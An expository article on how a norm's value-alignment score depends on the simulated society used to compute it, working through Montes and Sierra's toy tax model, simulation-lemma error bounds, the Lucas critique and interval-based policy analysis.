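# How a norm's alignment score depends on the simulated society behind it

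## How a simulated society gives a norm its score

Offline norm selection is a way of choosing rules for a society before anyone lives under them. A designer writes down the candidate rules, builds a computer simulation of the society, runs it many times under each candidate and grades the outcomes by how far they promote a value such as equality. The designer should then adopt the candidate with the best average grade. The method comes from research on multiagent systems, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents (programs, people or a mixture) sharing an environment. Its proponents intend it for software platforms as well as public policy.

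The average grade is the rule's alignment score in the simulated society. Whether the rule would score the same among real people depends on how closely the simulation resembles them.

### Norms, values and simulated agents

In this literature, a norm is a rule that a designer or an authority imposes on a population, such as a tax rate, a fine or a quota. Social scientists also use the word for conventions that spread without anyone decreeing them, which are a different subject. Some norms can't be broken, because the platform makes the forbidden move unavailable. When agents can break a norm, detection and punishment become part of the rule. Most norms contain numbers, and a set of norms with every number filled in is a normative system. For example, a 20% income tax with a 50% surcharge for evasion is a normative system, and raising the surcharge to 60% makes it a different one.

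*Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2022) follows the psychologist Shalom Schwartz in defining a value as an abstract belief about what is desirable, which holds across situations and serves as a standard for judging them. Equality, for example, leads to the goal of redistributing wealth in tax policy and of splitting chores evenly at home. The value itself is too abstract to measure, so the designer has to translate it into a concrete goal for the case at hand. The simulated agents have no part in the translation.

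The simulation is an agent-based model, in which many agents follow stated rules and their interactions produce the social outcome. Noriega and Plaza (2022), in *The Use of Agent-based Simulation of Public Policy Design*, recommend such models for policy work because the modeller can describe the individuals separately from the arrangements that govern them collectively. The behavioural rule determines what an agent does in a given situation. It can be as simple as "always pay" or as complex as a theory of motivation.

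Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, call their approach "fundamentally off-line" because they judge each norm by its effect on a simulated society. An online approach would revise norms while they are in force, for instance with a program that monitors the running system and amends the rules when conflicts appear. Offline design suits populations whose make-up the designer knows in advance, but it works poorly for open systems, where participants come and go and the rules may need to change with them.

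### How a norm changes the simulated world

Both definitions of the alignment score model the world as a labelled transition system, which consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions and a set T of transitions. Each transition leads from one state to another through an action. A state is a complete description of the society at one moment. In Montes and Sierra's version, an action combines what all the agents do at that moment. A path is a sequence of consecutive transitions from a starting state. It represents one simulated history, and the number of transitions in it is the horizon.

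A norm changes the transitions between states. *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of receiving a salary. Without taxes, this takes a person from a state with x in the bank to a state with x plus the salary. Under a 20% income tax, the same action leads to a state with x plus 0.8 of the salary. Montes and Sierra describe the effect slightly differently, as pruning the set of possible transitions to a subset.

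On both accounts, the norms alone do not determine what happens next, because the agents still choose among the actions open to them. How often the simulated society takes each path therefore depends partly on the behavioural rule.

### Two definitions of the score

The older definition, from Sierra and colleagues, scores movement. It represents a value as a preference over pairs of states: Prf(s, s′) is a number from −1 to +1 that expresses how much a given agent, with that value in mind, prefers the new state s′ to the old state s. The score of a norm is the average of this number over all steps of all paths that are possible under the norm. Listing every path is out of the question in a model of any size, so Sierra and colleagues sample x paths of l steps each and compute

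Algn(n, v) = (1 / (x × l)) × Σ Prf(s, s′)

with the sum running over every step of every sampled path. A positive result means that the norm n tends to move the society towards states the agent prefers with respect to the value v. The preferences belong to particular agents, so two citizens can give one norm different scores, and a score for the whole group requires some rule for merging them, such as the mean. To compare two norms, subtract: the score of the first minus the score of the second is the relative alignment.

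The formula gives every transition the same weight. Sierra and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since norms make some states more likely than others and agents rarely choose their actions with equal probability. They applied the definition to a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players moved at random. For some interpretations of "equality", the ranking of three tax rules changed depending on which moves the players could make.

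*Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) restates the idea for Markov decision processes, a standard model of decisions taken in sequence. In its driving example, a car is safe, unsafe or in an accident. Under the norm "always drive slow", the car stays safe at every step, so nothing changes and the score for safety is 0. Under the norm "drive fast when safe", the car can move towards an accident, and the score is about −0.22. This ranking is sensible, but a perfect safety record scores only zero because the formula measures improvement and the car was already safe. Barez and Torr add that the formalism had not yet been tested empirically.

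Montes and Sierra grade the place where the society ends up. They replace the preference over pairs with a value measure, a function f that gives each single state a grade from −1 (the state strongly opposes the value) through 0 to +1 (the state strongly promotes it). Write out(p) for the last state of a path p. The alignment score of a normative system N with respect to a value v is then

Algn(N, v) = E[f(out(P))]

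where P is a random path of the society under N, and E is the expected value, the average over paths weighted by how often the model produces them. Nobody works out this expectation exactly. One runs the model many times up to the horizon, grades each final state and takes the mean. The grades lie between −1 and +1, so with 500 runs the standard error of that mean is at most 1/√500, or about 0.045. Extra runs shrink this sampling error and have no effect on any mistake built into the model.

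Montes and Sierra explain the change of definition in their 2021 paper. They take the position of a policy-maker, such as a tax authority, who can see the state of the whole society and has a target for it, but does not care how the society got there. As a result, a history that passes through mass poverty and recovers gets the same grade as one of steady comfort if both end the same way. The 2022 paper mentions, but does not adopt, the obvious fixes of grading every state along the path and taking the average or the minimum.

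The two definitions rank norms identically if the preference for one state over another is the difference between their grades, f(s′) − f(s), and every norm has the same starting conditions and horizon. The intermediate grades along any path then cancel, so the average change per step equals the final grade minus the initial grade, divided by the number of steps. One of the four equality preferences in the paper by Sierra and colleagues has this form. It takes the gap between two players' accumulated gains, as a share of the larger gain, and subtracts the gap after the step from the gap before it. The other three include the agent's personal gain at each step, so they depend on the path taken as well as the final state.

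### A society of two hundred taxpayers

Montes and Sierra illustrate their method on a toy tax system that is not meant to reflect real tax policy. It has 200 agents. Ten of them are evaders, a number they describe as arbitrary. Each agent starts with a random amount of wealth between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. The model ranks the agents by wealth and divides them into five groups of 40, from group 1 (the poorest) to group 5 (the richest). A state of this society consists of every agent's wealth and group.

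Four norms govern each step:

- The collection norm sets a tax rate for each group, as a fraction of the agent's current wealth. The proceeds go into a common fund, which grows by 5%.
- The redistribution norm fixes what share of the fund goes back to each group. The five shares add up to 1, and the members of a group split theirs equally, evaders included.
- The detection norm sets the probability of catching an evader in any one step. Montes and Sierra cap it at one half, in recognition of the difficulties that tax authorities face.
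- The fine norm sets what a caught evader pays on top of the tax due. The total cannot exceed what the evader owns.

Five rates, five shares, one probability and one fine make twelve numbers. Any permitted choice of the twelve is a normative system.

Evaders try to evade at every step, and the other 190 agents always pay. Evaders don't reconsider after a fine, and honest agents don't start cheating when they see evaders prosper. Montes and Sierra left out such reasoning to keep the example small, but their general method allows for it.

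### Turning equality and fairness into numbers

For equality they use the Gini index, a common measure of how unevenly a population holds its wealth or income. Take the absolute difference in wealth between every two agents, average these differences over all pairs, and divide by twice the mean wealth:

GI = Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2 × n² × x̄)

Here xᵢ is the wealth of agent i, n is the number of agents, x̄ is their mean wealth, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs. The index is 0 when all agents own the same amount and approaches 1 when one agent owns everything. The value measure for equality is 1 − 2 × GI, which maps the index to the scale from −1 to +1. A Gini index of 0 gives a value of +1, and an index of 0.5 gives 0.

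The Gini index is one of several formulas for income inequality. *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* (Osman, 2025), an overview by one of the researchers behind the first definition, lists the Palma ratio and the Theil index as others. It argues that the meaning of a value depends on context and that systems should learn it from the people concerned, whereas in the tax model the designer chooses the formula.

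Fairness here means only that evaders should end up poor. It is measured as twice the share of evaders who are in the poorest group at the end, minus 1, so the grade is +1 if all ten are there and −1 if none are. The poorest group has 40 members, which leaves room for all ten evaders. With more than 40 evaders, the top grade would be out of reach and the formula would need adjusting. The formula leaves out honest agents, so a normative system can impoverish a large number of them without lowering its fairness grade.

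Montes and Sierra grade both values together by multiplying the two grades, and they keep the product negative when both grades are negative. This is strict, since a state with 0.8 on each value gets only 0.64.

### Searching for the best norms

Finding good norms means searching for the twelve numbers that give the highest score. The score can only be estimated from simulation runs and has no formula to differentiate, so the usual methods that follow a slope uphill do not work. Montes and Sierra use a genetic algorithm, a search procedure loosely modelled on breeding. It begins with 100 random normative systems and estimates the score of each from 500 simulated paths of 10 steps, which makes 50,000 paths per generation. It then draws two systems at random and keeps the better one as a parent, finds a second parent in the same way, and blends the parents' numbers to produce offspring. The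 offspring replace the old population, except that the five best systems of the old generation are carried over in place of the five worst of the new.

The search stops when a system scores above 0.9, when 50 rounds pass without improvement, or after 500 rounds in all. Montes and Sierra call the results optimal, which is too strong. For equality and fairness taken singly, the systems they report scored above 0.9, but the procedure doesn't rule out better ones.

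| Value | Tax rates, groups 1 to 5 (%) | Shares of the fund, groups 1 to 5 (%) | Detection (%) | Fine (%) | Score | Score with no norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 44 | 61 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| Fairness | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 45 | 56 | 0.93 | −0.59 |
| Both combined | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 | 31 | 77 | 0.66 | −0.22 |

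An equality score of 0.95 means a Gini index of about 0.025 after ten steps, which is close to perfect equality. A fairness score of 0.93 means that, on average, between nine and ten of the ten evaders finish in the poorest group.

The last column gives the scores of a society with no taxes, no detection and no fines, where everyone keeps their starting wealth. These scores depend only on the starting population. Wealth spread evenly between 0 and 100 has a Gini index of one third, which gives an equality grade of about 0.33. A random evader has a one-in-five chance of belonging to the poorest fifth, which gives a fairness grade of about −0.6. More than a third of the equality score of 0.95 was therefore present before any norm applied. The relative alignment, which is the gain over this starting score, better reflects the norms' effect. It is 0.61 for equality and 1.52 for fairness. Montes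 and Sierra also divide this gain among the four norms using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort. For equality, this method attributes 0.50 of the 0.61 to the collection norm.

A system can score high on one value and poorly on the other. The system that scores 0.95 for equality scores −0.28 for fairness, and in the run that Montes and Sierra plot, most of the evaders end up as the richest members of a nearly equal society. The system built for fairness is less lopsided, scoring 0.60 for equality. It moves evaders down the wealth ranking mainly by taxing the upper groups, where undetected evaders collect, and giving the money to the middle; fines matter less. Many law-abiding agents also lose money this way, which narrows the wealth distribution as a side effect.

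How the scores for different values are combined also affects which norms are chosen. When the search maximises the product of the two scores, it finds a system that scores 0.71 for equality and 0.88 for fairness. Montes and Sierra also ran a search that maximises the lower of the two scores, and it finds a different system, which scores 0.74 on each.

### Stating a norm's support for a value instead

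A designer can also score norms without simulating anything. In *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018) treat a norm's support for a value as an input. Somebody supplies a rate for each norm and value, between −1 (the norm totally demotes the value) and +1 (it totally promotes it). In their example of airport border control, a norm that lets all passengers cross without formalities gets +1 for free movement and −1 for safety. Norms that oblige passengers to register a passport or fill in a form get the reverse.

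The regulator also states which values the society prefers, and the method converts these preferences into weights. It multiplies each norm's rates by the weights and adds the results to get the norm's total. If the society puts free movement first, the open border has a positive total and the paperwork has a negative one. A linear program then selects a set of norms with high total support, without combining norms that contradict or duplicate one another. It can also take the cost of the norms into account. With 5,000 candidate norms and randomly assigned values, the median solving time was under four minutes.

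The rates may come from a regulator's estimates or a survey of citizens' opinions. An ethical theory can also supply them by judging the act that the norm commands or forbids, so that a duty to do something praiseworthy counts as promoting the value regardless of its consequences. Montes and Sierra read the approach of Serramia and colleagues as implicitly deontological, of this last kind, and complain that it introduces the support function "without further justification". Their own position is consequentialist, so they hold that how far a norm supports a value depends on its outcomes.

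The complaint seems right for values like economic equality. Nobody can tell from the wording of a tax code how far ten rounds of it will narrow the distribution of wealth, and few people would have guessed that a system with a 61% fine would leave most evaders rich. The complaint is weaker for other values, such as privacy. A ban on opening other people's letters supports privacy by its content, so a simulation would add little.

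The consequentialist reply has a further difficulty. Montes and Sierra write that support must be "empirically assessed", but they assess simulated outcomes. A modeller who writes agents that always pay has made an assumption about the world, as has an expert who rates a norm at +0.8. The modeller's assumptions have the advantage of being explicit, so another researcher can change one, run the model again and see what happens to the score.

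### What the designer has to supply

For a given set of norms, five inputs determine the simulated score. The household water model that Noriega and Plaza sketch for a medium-sized city illustrates what each input involves for a real policy.

| Input | Tax model | Household water model |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural rule | 10 agents always try to evade, 190 always pay | A household acts only when it has the opportunity, the capability and the motivation |
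| Transitions | Taxes, fines and redistribution, with 5% growth of the fund | Water supply, litres per shower, savings from a better toilet, invoices, subsidies, economic and demographic change |
| Starting population | 200 agents, wealth uniform from 0 to 100 | Households with ages, incomes and sizes from census data, and a profile of values |
| Horizon | 10 steps | Set by the policy goal, for example five years |
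| Value measure | 1 − 2 × GI, or the share of evaders in the poorest group, rescaled | Progress towards a threshold, for example a 15% cut in domestic use |

Some entries in the right-hand column can be measured, such as incomes or the water a shower uses. A household's motivation, which goes into the behavioural rule, is much harder to observe. Montes and Sierra expect the best normative system to depend on this kind of input, namely how the agents reason and the proportions of each kind of agent, but their tax model holds both fixed.

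## What the definition implies when the model is wrong

Every simulated society contains arbitrary choices, such as the number of evaders in Montes and Sierra's tax model. We can use the definition of the alignment score to calculate how much error a bad choice can introduce. The score is an average over paths, weighted by how often the simulation produces each one. Real people under the same norm would produce some paths more often and others less often, so the average could be different.

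M is a norm's score with the model's weights, and R is its score with the real ones. The designer wants to know R but can only estimate M.

### Sampling error and model error

The distance between the estimate and the real score has two parts:

estimate − R = (estimate − M) + (M − R)

The difference between the estimate and M is sampling error. With 500 runs, the estimate's standard error is at most 0.045, and it is that large only if half the runs end in a state graded +1 and half in a state graded −1. For a score as high as 0.95, most grades must be near the top of the scale, so the standard error is at most about 0.014. With 50,000 runs, both maximums are a tenth as large.

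The difference between M and R is model error, and more runs don't change it. If a simulation has the wrong number of evaders, running it more often only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong score. The economist Charles Manski (2026) makes the same distinction for research with real data in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*. He separates statistical imprecision from identification problems, which remain even with an unlimited sample, and considers identification problems often dominant. They are almost bound to dominate in norm selection, because extra runs take only computing time and add no information about the society.

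### How small errors add up over a path

A limit on model error requires a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they give any one event. If the distance between model and reality is 0.02, and the model gives a 30% chance that tax revenue falls next year, the real chance is between 28% and 32%. The same margin applies to every other event. One minus the distance is the overlap, the share of probability that the two sets have in common.

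Now let the model and the real society start from the same state, and let their probabilities for the next state differ by at most ε, whatever the current state. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, follow the overlap from step to step. After one step it is at least 1 − ε. Each further step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε of what was left, so after n steps the overlap is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. At most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ of the probability can therefore sit on different final states. Grades run from −1 to +1, so moving probability from one state to another changes the average by at most twice the amount moved:

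|M − R| ≤ 2 × (1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ)

For ε = 0.02 and the tax model's horizon of ten steps, 0.98¹⁰ is about 0.82, so the two scores can differ by up to 0.37. A norm that scores 0.95 in the model could score as low as 0.58 in reality.

| Largest error per step (ε) | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 1.27 |
| 0.02 | 0.37 | 1.27 | 1.73 |
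| 0.05 | 0.80 | 1.85 | 1.99 |

The scale is only 2 units long, so the entries near 2 rule out almost nothing. A mismatch between the starting populations raises the limits, because the overlap then begins below 1. If the two starting populations are 0.05 apart, the limit for ε = 0.02 and ten steps rises from 0.37 to 0.45.

No tighter formula is possible for someone who knows only ε and n. Lobel and Parr prove this for their own version with a two-state example, which carries over to norms. For example, a model might assume that a tax office keeps society in a state graded +1 forever, when the real office has a 2% chance each year of collapsing and leaving society at −1 permanently. The model score is 1. The real score after ten years is about 0.817 − 0.183 = 0.634, which is lower by exactly the amount the formula allows.

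The older score of Sierra and colleagues is a little safer in this respect because it averages a preference over all the steps of a path. Early steps, when the model and the society have had less time to diverge, count as much as late ones. If the simulation draws paths with the model's own probabilities, the limit for ε = 0.02 and ten steps is about 0.21.

### When a ranking is safe

A designer who only wants the better of two norms can tolerate some error in both scores. Let e(A) and e(B) be the largest possible model errors for norms A and B. In the worst case the model overrates A by e(A) and underrates B by e(B), so

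R(A) − R(B) ≥ M(A) − M(B) − e(A) − e(B)

A's lead over B in the model guarantees a lead in the real society only if it exceeds the sum of the two error limits. With a smaller lead, a rank reversal is possible, where A ranks above B in the model but below B in the real society. When both errors can be as large as 0.37, A has to lead by more than 0.73 in the model.

None of the tax model's comparisons on equality passes this test. The system built for equality scores 0.95 on that value, 0.35 more than the system built for fairness, which scores 0.60. Even its lead over a society with no norms is only 0.61. The error per step would have to stay below about 0.009 for the first comparison to be safe and below about 0.016 for the second. Some comparisons on fairness do pass. On that value, the fairness system leads the equality system by 1.21 and a society with no norms by 1.52, and both leads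 are large enough to be safe with an error of 0.02 per step. These figures leave out sampling error, which a careful designer would add.

The same reasoning limits the loss from a wrong choice. Lobel and Parr show that the plan that looks best in a faulty model falls short of the best real plan by at most twice the model's largest error. Likewise, if each score can be off by 0.37, the norm that scores highest in simulation can fall short of the best real norm by up to 0.73. Picking the top scorer from thousands of candidates also favours norms that the model overrates.

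### Two hundred agents at once

An ε of 0.02 refers to error in the state of the whole society, which lists every agent's wealth. The model therefore gets the next state wrong if it gets even one agent's wealth wrong.

Suppose 200 agents act independently. In the model, each agent is certain to pay taxes, but in reality each pays with probability 0.99, so the model is off by only 0.01 per agent. The real chance that all 200 pay is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13. In the model this outcome has probability 1, so the total variation distance for a single step is about 0.87. After two steps, the limit on the difference in scores is 1.96, which is too loose to be useful. To keep the joint error at 0.02, the model's error for each agent would have to be about 0.0001.

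The distance is smaller when behaviour in the model is random. If each agent pays with probability 0.50 in the model and 0.51 in reality, the joint distance is only about 0.11, because the number of payers varies widely in both. Over ten steps, though, a distance of 0.11 per step still allows the scores to differ by around 1.4. No behavioural model of real taxpayers is likely to be accurate enough for the bound to be useful to a designer.

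Real scores may be much steadier than this bound implies. The bound has to allow for a value measure that gives opposite grades to two societies that differ only in one person's bank balance, and the Gini index is far less sensitive than that. If wealth is spread evenly from 0 to 100 across 200 agents and one agent with 50 loses it all, the index rises from 0.333 to about 0.338, and the equality grade falls by less than 0.01.

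Over ten steps, 200 agents make 2,000 decisions. With an error of 0.01 in each, about 20 decisions will differ between the model and reality. If each of these changes the expected final grade by at most 0.01, including knock-on effects, the scores differ by at most 0.2.

Errors in the simulated behaviour may not be independent or stay small. Agents may copy one another, so that one agent's evasion leads to fifty more, or a scandal could make everyone stop paying in the same year. The effect of an error also depends on the value measure. The fairness score depends on how many of the ten evaders are in the poorest group, so a single evader moving into or out of that group changes it by 0.2. An error in behaviour that hardly affects the equality score could therefore have a large effect on the fairness score of the same norms.

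### The simulation lemma

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. Such programs often practise in a model of their environment, so their designers need to know how closely results in the model match those in the real environment. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh answered this question in 2002 with a result now known as the simulation lemma. For a given policy, or rule for choosing actions, the lemma gives an upper limit on the difference between the total reward earned in the model and in the real environment. For a designer of norms, the norm and the agents' behavioural rule together take the place of the policy and its environment.

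In the usual version, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps ahead is weighted by γᵗ, for some γ below 1. If the model has the rewards right and its transition probabilities are off by at most ε in total variation, the model's total and the true total differ by at most γε/(1 − γ)². This bound grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps that matter. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this growth as the reason some researchers run a learned model for fewer than ten steps at a time. Montes and Sierra's alignment score is less sensitive to model error because it grades only the last state. Its error grows at first in proportion to the horizon, whereas a total of rewards picks up the accumulated drift at every step.

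The original lemma is also looser than it needs to be. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.02, it allows an error of 198, although no policy can earn more than 100. The standard proof adds another 2% of misplaced probability at each step, so the total eventually exceeds 100%. Lobel and Parr track the overlap between the real and modelled distributions and get a limit of about 66. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites their result to argue that improvements must now come from how researchers train simulators, since sharper analysis can add little. A designer of norms likewise has to improve the model or find out where its errors are.

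Later versions of the lemma help with the second task. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) replaces the largest error with the average error over the situations that the policy reaches in the model, so a mistake about a situation that never comes up does not affect the limit. The survey also describes a version for models learned from data, in which one term of the limit is the model's error on the data and the other is the difference between the policy being evaluated and the policy in use when the data were collected. Applied to norms, this means that a model fitted to a society under its present taxes may be accurate for small changes but poor for a radical reform.

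### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

The condition for a safe ranking adds the two errors together because it assumes nothing about their direction. Often they point the same way. Write d(A) for M(A) − R(A), the amount by which the model overrates norm A, and d(B) likewise. The real relative alignment is then

R(A) − R(B) = M(A) − M(B) − (d(A) − d(B))

If the model overrates both norms by 0.3, the errors cancel and the difference between their scores is correct, though both scores are badly wrong. If it overrates the equality system by 0.4 and scores the fairness system correctly, the real equality scores are 0.55 for the equality system and 0.60 for the fairness system, so the ranking reverses.

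A mistake that applies to both norms can produce unequal errors in their scores. Suppose the real population starts with a Gini index of 0.5, but the model starts it at one third. With no norms in force, nobody's wealth changes, so the model's score for that option is 0.33 too high. A strongly redistributive norm might bring either population close to equality, so its score would hardly depend on the starting point. The model would then understate how much the norm improves on having no norms.

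### The Lucas critique

Economists have a general reason to expect errors that vary with the policy. In 1976 Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, criticised the way governments used large statistical models of the economy. Forecasters described the economy by an equation of the form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, eₜ)

where y is the state of the economy, x contains the policy, e is a random shock and θ is a set of numbers estimated from past data. To compare policies, they changed x and ran the equation forward with θ fixed. Lucas objected that θ summarises how people decide to spend, invest and set prices. Those decisions depend on what people expect, which depends on the policy. He therefore replaced θ with θ(λ), where λ stands for the parameters of the policy rule. In norm selection, θ corresponds to the behavioural rule and λ to the normative system. His conclusion was that "any change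 in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models".

His best-known example concerns inflation and output. A firm sees the price of its own product but not the general price level. When its price rises faster than it expected prices in general to rise, it attributes part of the increase to stronger demand and produces more. As long as average inflation is steady, the data show higher output in periods of higher inflation, and the fitted equation makes it look as if the government could raise output by allowing more inflation. If the government keeps inflation permanently higher, firms come to expect it, and the extra output disappears.

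A wrong model can also underestimate a policy's effect. Lucas estimated that the 1962 US investment tax credit might have provided several times more stimulus than a leading study indicated. Behaviour can change quickly, too. When everyone knows that an income tax surcharge is temporary, people immediately spend a larger share of their after-tax income.

In Lucas's view, a model can predict next quarter's figures well under the existing policy and still be useless for comparing that policy with another. Similarly, a close match between a simulated society and data collected under the current norm does not show how people would act under a new one.

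The tax model is a clear example of this weakness. Under the system built for both values combined, members of the second-poorest group owe 79% of their wealth at every step, and the authority catches an evader 31% of the time. Under the system built for equality, the same group owes 29%, and the authority catches an evader 44% of the time. The temptation to evade is plainly greater under the first system, but the model has ten evaders under both. The search compares thousands of such systems while holding evasion fixed, even though it is the behaviour most likely to differ between them.

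The critique does not establish how large the errors are. People may be slow to notice a new rule, or may obey it out of habit. *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation* (2019) accepts that a policy can change the rules by which people work, save and invest, and extends the problem to any statistical model of the economy. It attributes some of the instability to causes other than policy, such as jumps in energy prices. Lucas thought that responses to an announced and well-understood rule were predictable in principle, if past data showed how behaviour had varied with the rule. Published norms are announced, but the data are harder to find when a search proposes taxes unlike any that people have lived under.

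### Agents who adapt inside the model

One reply is to let the simulated agents respond to the norm. Evans, Ganesh and colleagues (2025), in *ADAGE*, accept that fixed behavioural rules expose agent-based models to the Lucas critique. They mention a housing market model whose creators had to redefine the agents' behaviour after a change in regulation. In the outer layer of their own framework, a designer sets the parameters of the environment, such as tax rates. In the inner layer, the agents observe those parameters and use reinforcement learning to work out how to act under them. The framework generalises the AI Economist, an earlier system for designing taxes.

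In the tax experiment, simulated households choose how much to work and save, and a government sets taxes on income and assets. A fixed formula defines each household's welfare, which rises with consumption and falls with work, and the government maximises total welfare. The taxes it learned produced higher welfare than having no taxes. Households worked less, consumed more and saved a smaller share, so their behaviour changed with the policy, as Lucas said it should.

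Evans and colleagues rightly claim only that this helps to mitigate the critique. The agents adapt to each tax, but the formula for what they want stays the same. A norm can also change what people want, for example when a fine weakens their own motives to cooperate, and an agent with fixed wants cannot reproduce that. The modeller no longer has to guess how people behave under each norm, but does have to guess their goals and how well they pursue them. Those may be more stable than behaviour, but the experiment doesn't test this because it compares simulated households only with other simulated households.

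*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) offers another version of the reply. Agents built on language models can reason about a changed environment without following a fixed rule, so the critique should apply less to them. They are more flexible than the 190 taxpayers who always pay, but whether their reasoning leads to the choices people would make is an empirical question.

### Intervals in place of single scores

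Some assumptions cannot be checked before a norm takes effect, such as how many people would evade a new tax. Manski (2011), in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, argues that analysts should then report a range of outcomes. His "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that the stronger the assumptions behind a conclusion, the less credible it is. When several contradictory assumptions all fit the data, an analyst can keep any one of them without fear of refutation, and the precision of the resulting prediction comes from that choice. Manski calls it "wishful extrapolation" when analysts use untenable assumptions to predict new situations. They commonly assume that people will respond in the new situation as they did in the old one, which is the assumption that Lucas attacked.

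Manski's main example is the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of proposed laws for the US Congress. In March 2010 it predicted that a major health care reform would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years, and it gave no margin of error. For the following decade it gave only a broad range, explaining that people's health, insurance and medical practice might change unpredictably. Manski points out that such changes could also begin soon after the law passed, so there was no good reason for the uncertainty to start in year eleven.

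The usual objection to reporting a range is that it is impractical. A fellow econometrician told Manski that a client needs a single number. Manski answers that most people give sensible probabilities when asked, and he sees no reason to think policy-makers are less able. His later paper adds that people who disagree about strong assumptions can often agree on conclusions drawn from weak ones. Still, a wide range makes a decision harder, and choosing between norms under several models requires a separate decision rule.

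The designer could run the model with every number of evaders that the evidence allows, such as five to sixty, and report the lowest and highest alignment scores. The range of the difference between two norms' scores is more useful than the range of each score. Suppose norm A scores between 0.5 and 0.9 and norm B between 0.4 and 0.8, depending on the number of evaders. The ranges overlap, yet A may lead by 0.1 at every number, because the uncertainty affects both scores alike. If the number of evaders depends on the norm, however, the designer has to let it differ between A and B. The comparison could then pair A's lowest score of 0.5 with B's highest of 0.8, so A's lead would no longer be certain.

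## The tax model worked through by hand

Montes and Sierra's tax model is simple enough that we can work out by hand which assumptions produce its equality score. The arithmetic below is not theirs and uses a simplified version of their society. At each step, every agent pays the same fraction τ of its wealth into a fund, which grows by 5% and is then shared equally among all agents. We first assume that nobody evades the tax.

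### One multiplication per step

An agent with wealth x keeps (1 − τ)x after tax. The tax raises τ times the mean wealth x̄ per agent, so everyone gets back 1.05 × τ × x̄:

new x = (1 − τ) × x + 1.05 × τ × x̄

The payment is the same for everyone, so it does not change the difference between any two agents. The tax has already shrunk that difference by the factor 1 − τ. Mean wealth, meanwhile, rises by the factor 1 + 0.05τ, because the taxed part has grown. The Gini index is the average difference divided by twice the mean, so

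new GI = GI × (1 − τ) / (1 + 0.05τ)

With a 30% tax, the multiplier is 0.7/1.015, or about 0.69, so ten steps multiply the index by about 0.024. If wealth is initially spread evenly between 0 and 100, the index falls from one third to 0.008, which gives an equality score of 0.98.

The five tax rates in Montes and Sierra's equality system average about 27%. A flat tax at that rate scores 0.97. Their full model, which has unequal rates, unequal shares and ten evaders, scores 0.95, so the short formula captures most of what happens. The short formula also gives a starting score of 0.33, while they report 0.34. The results differ because their formula for the index counts each agent's zero difference from itself, which with 200 agents lowers the index just enough to change the rounding.

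### Collecting taxes or handing them back

A flat tax alone doesn't change the Gini index. If everyone loses 30%, the differences between people and the mean both shrink by 30%. The index falls only when the money is returned in equal amounts.

Montes and Sierra give the opposite explanation. They suggest that collecting taxes narrows the distribution and that redistributing them only shifts it. They base this on Shapley values, which attribute 0.50 of the gain in equality to the collection norm and 0.03 to the redistribution norm.

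We can check this by applying one step of their equality system to five honest agents, one for each wealth group, who own 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The Gini index falls from 0.320 to 0.315 when the agents pay, then to 0.208 when they get their shares of the fund, so nearly all of the fall comes from redistribution.

The Shapley value doesn't reflect this because Montes and Sierra remove the redistribution norm by setting every group's share to one fifth, which is equal redistribution. The shares in their equality system are already not far from one fifth, so the change makes little difference and the norm gets little credit. The 0.50 is for tax collection in a society that already redistributes the money equally.

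### A long horizon hides the starting population

Wealth in a real society can be much more concentrated than in the model. Suppose the Gini index starts at 0.8, so that the equality score before any tax is −0.60. Under the 30% tax, the score after ten steps is 0.96, close to the original population's 0.98. After one step, however, it is only −0.10, compared with 0.54 for the original population.

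Each step of the tax multiplies the inequality index by 0.69, whatever its value, so ten steps remove about 98% of any starting inequality. The starting population therefore has little effect on the ten-step scores, but it matters a great deal to anyone who lives through the first few steps. The concentrated society takes eight steps to score above 0.9, and the original one takes six.

In this model, an error in the starting population fades as the horizon lengthens, because the tax keeps pulling everyone towards the mean. In the worst case, errors build up instead. An error in the starting population also cannot reverse the ranking of two flat taxes, because the higher rate always has the smaller multiplier and so gives the higher equality score from any starting point.

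### Adding income

The model has no wages, profits or spending. Only taxes and the growth of the fund change anyone's wealth, so nothing recreates the inequality that the tax removes.

Suppose instead that agents also earn an income after each round of taxes, averaging 10 per step with a Gini index of 0.5, and that richer agents earn more. Define the spread as the Gini index times the mean, which is half the average difference between two agents. The spread of wealth starts at 50/3, or about 16.7, and a 30% tax cuts it to 11.7. Incomes have a spread of 0.5 × 10 = 5. Because richer agents earn more, the two spreads add up to 16.7 again, so each step ends with exactly the spread it began with.

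The score still improves, because mean wealth rises from 50 to about 165 in ten steps, while the average difference in wealth between two agents is as large at the end as it was at the start. The final Gini index is 16.7/165, or 0.10, and the score is 0.80. If agents earn their income before each tax instead of after, the score is 0.86.

If everyone also spends 10 per step on living costs, this equal spending cancels the rise in mean wealth that came from income but doesn't affect the differences in wealth between people. After ten steps, mean wealth is only 58, and the score is 0.43.

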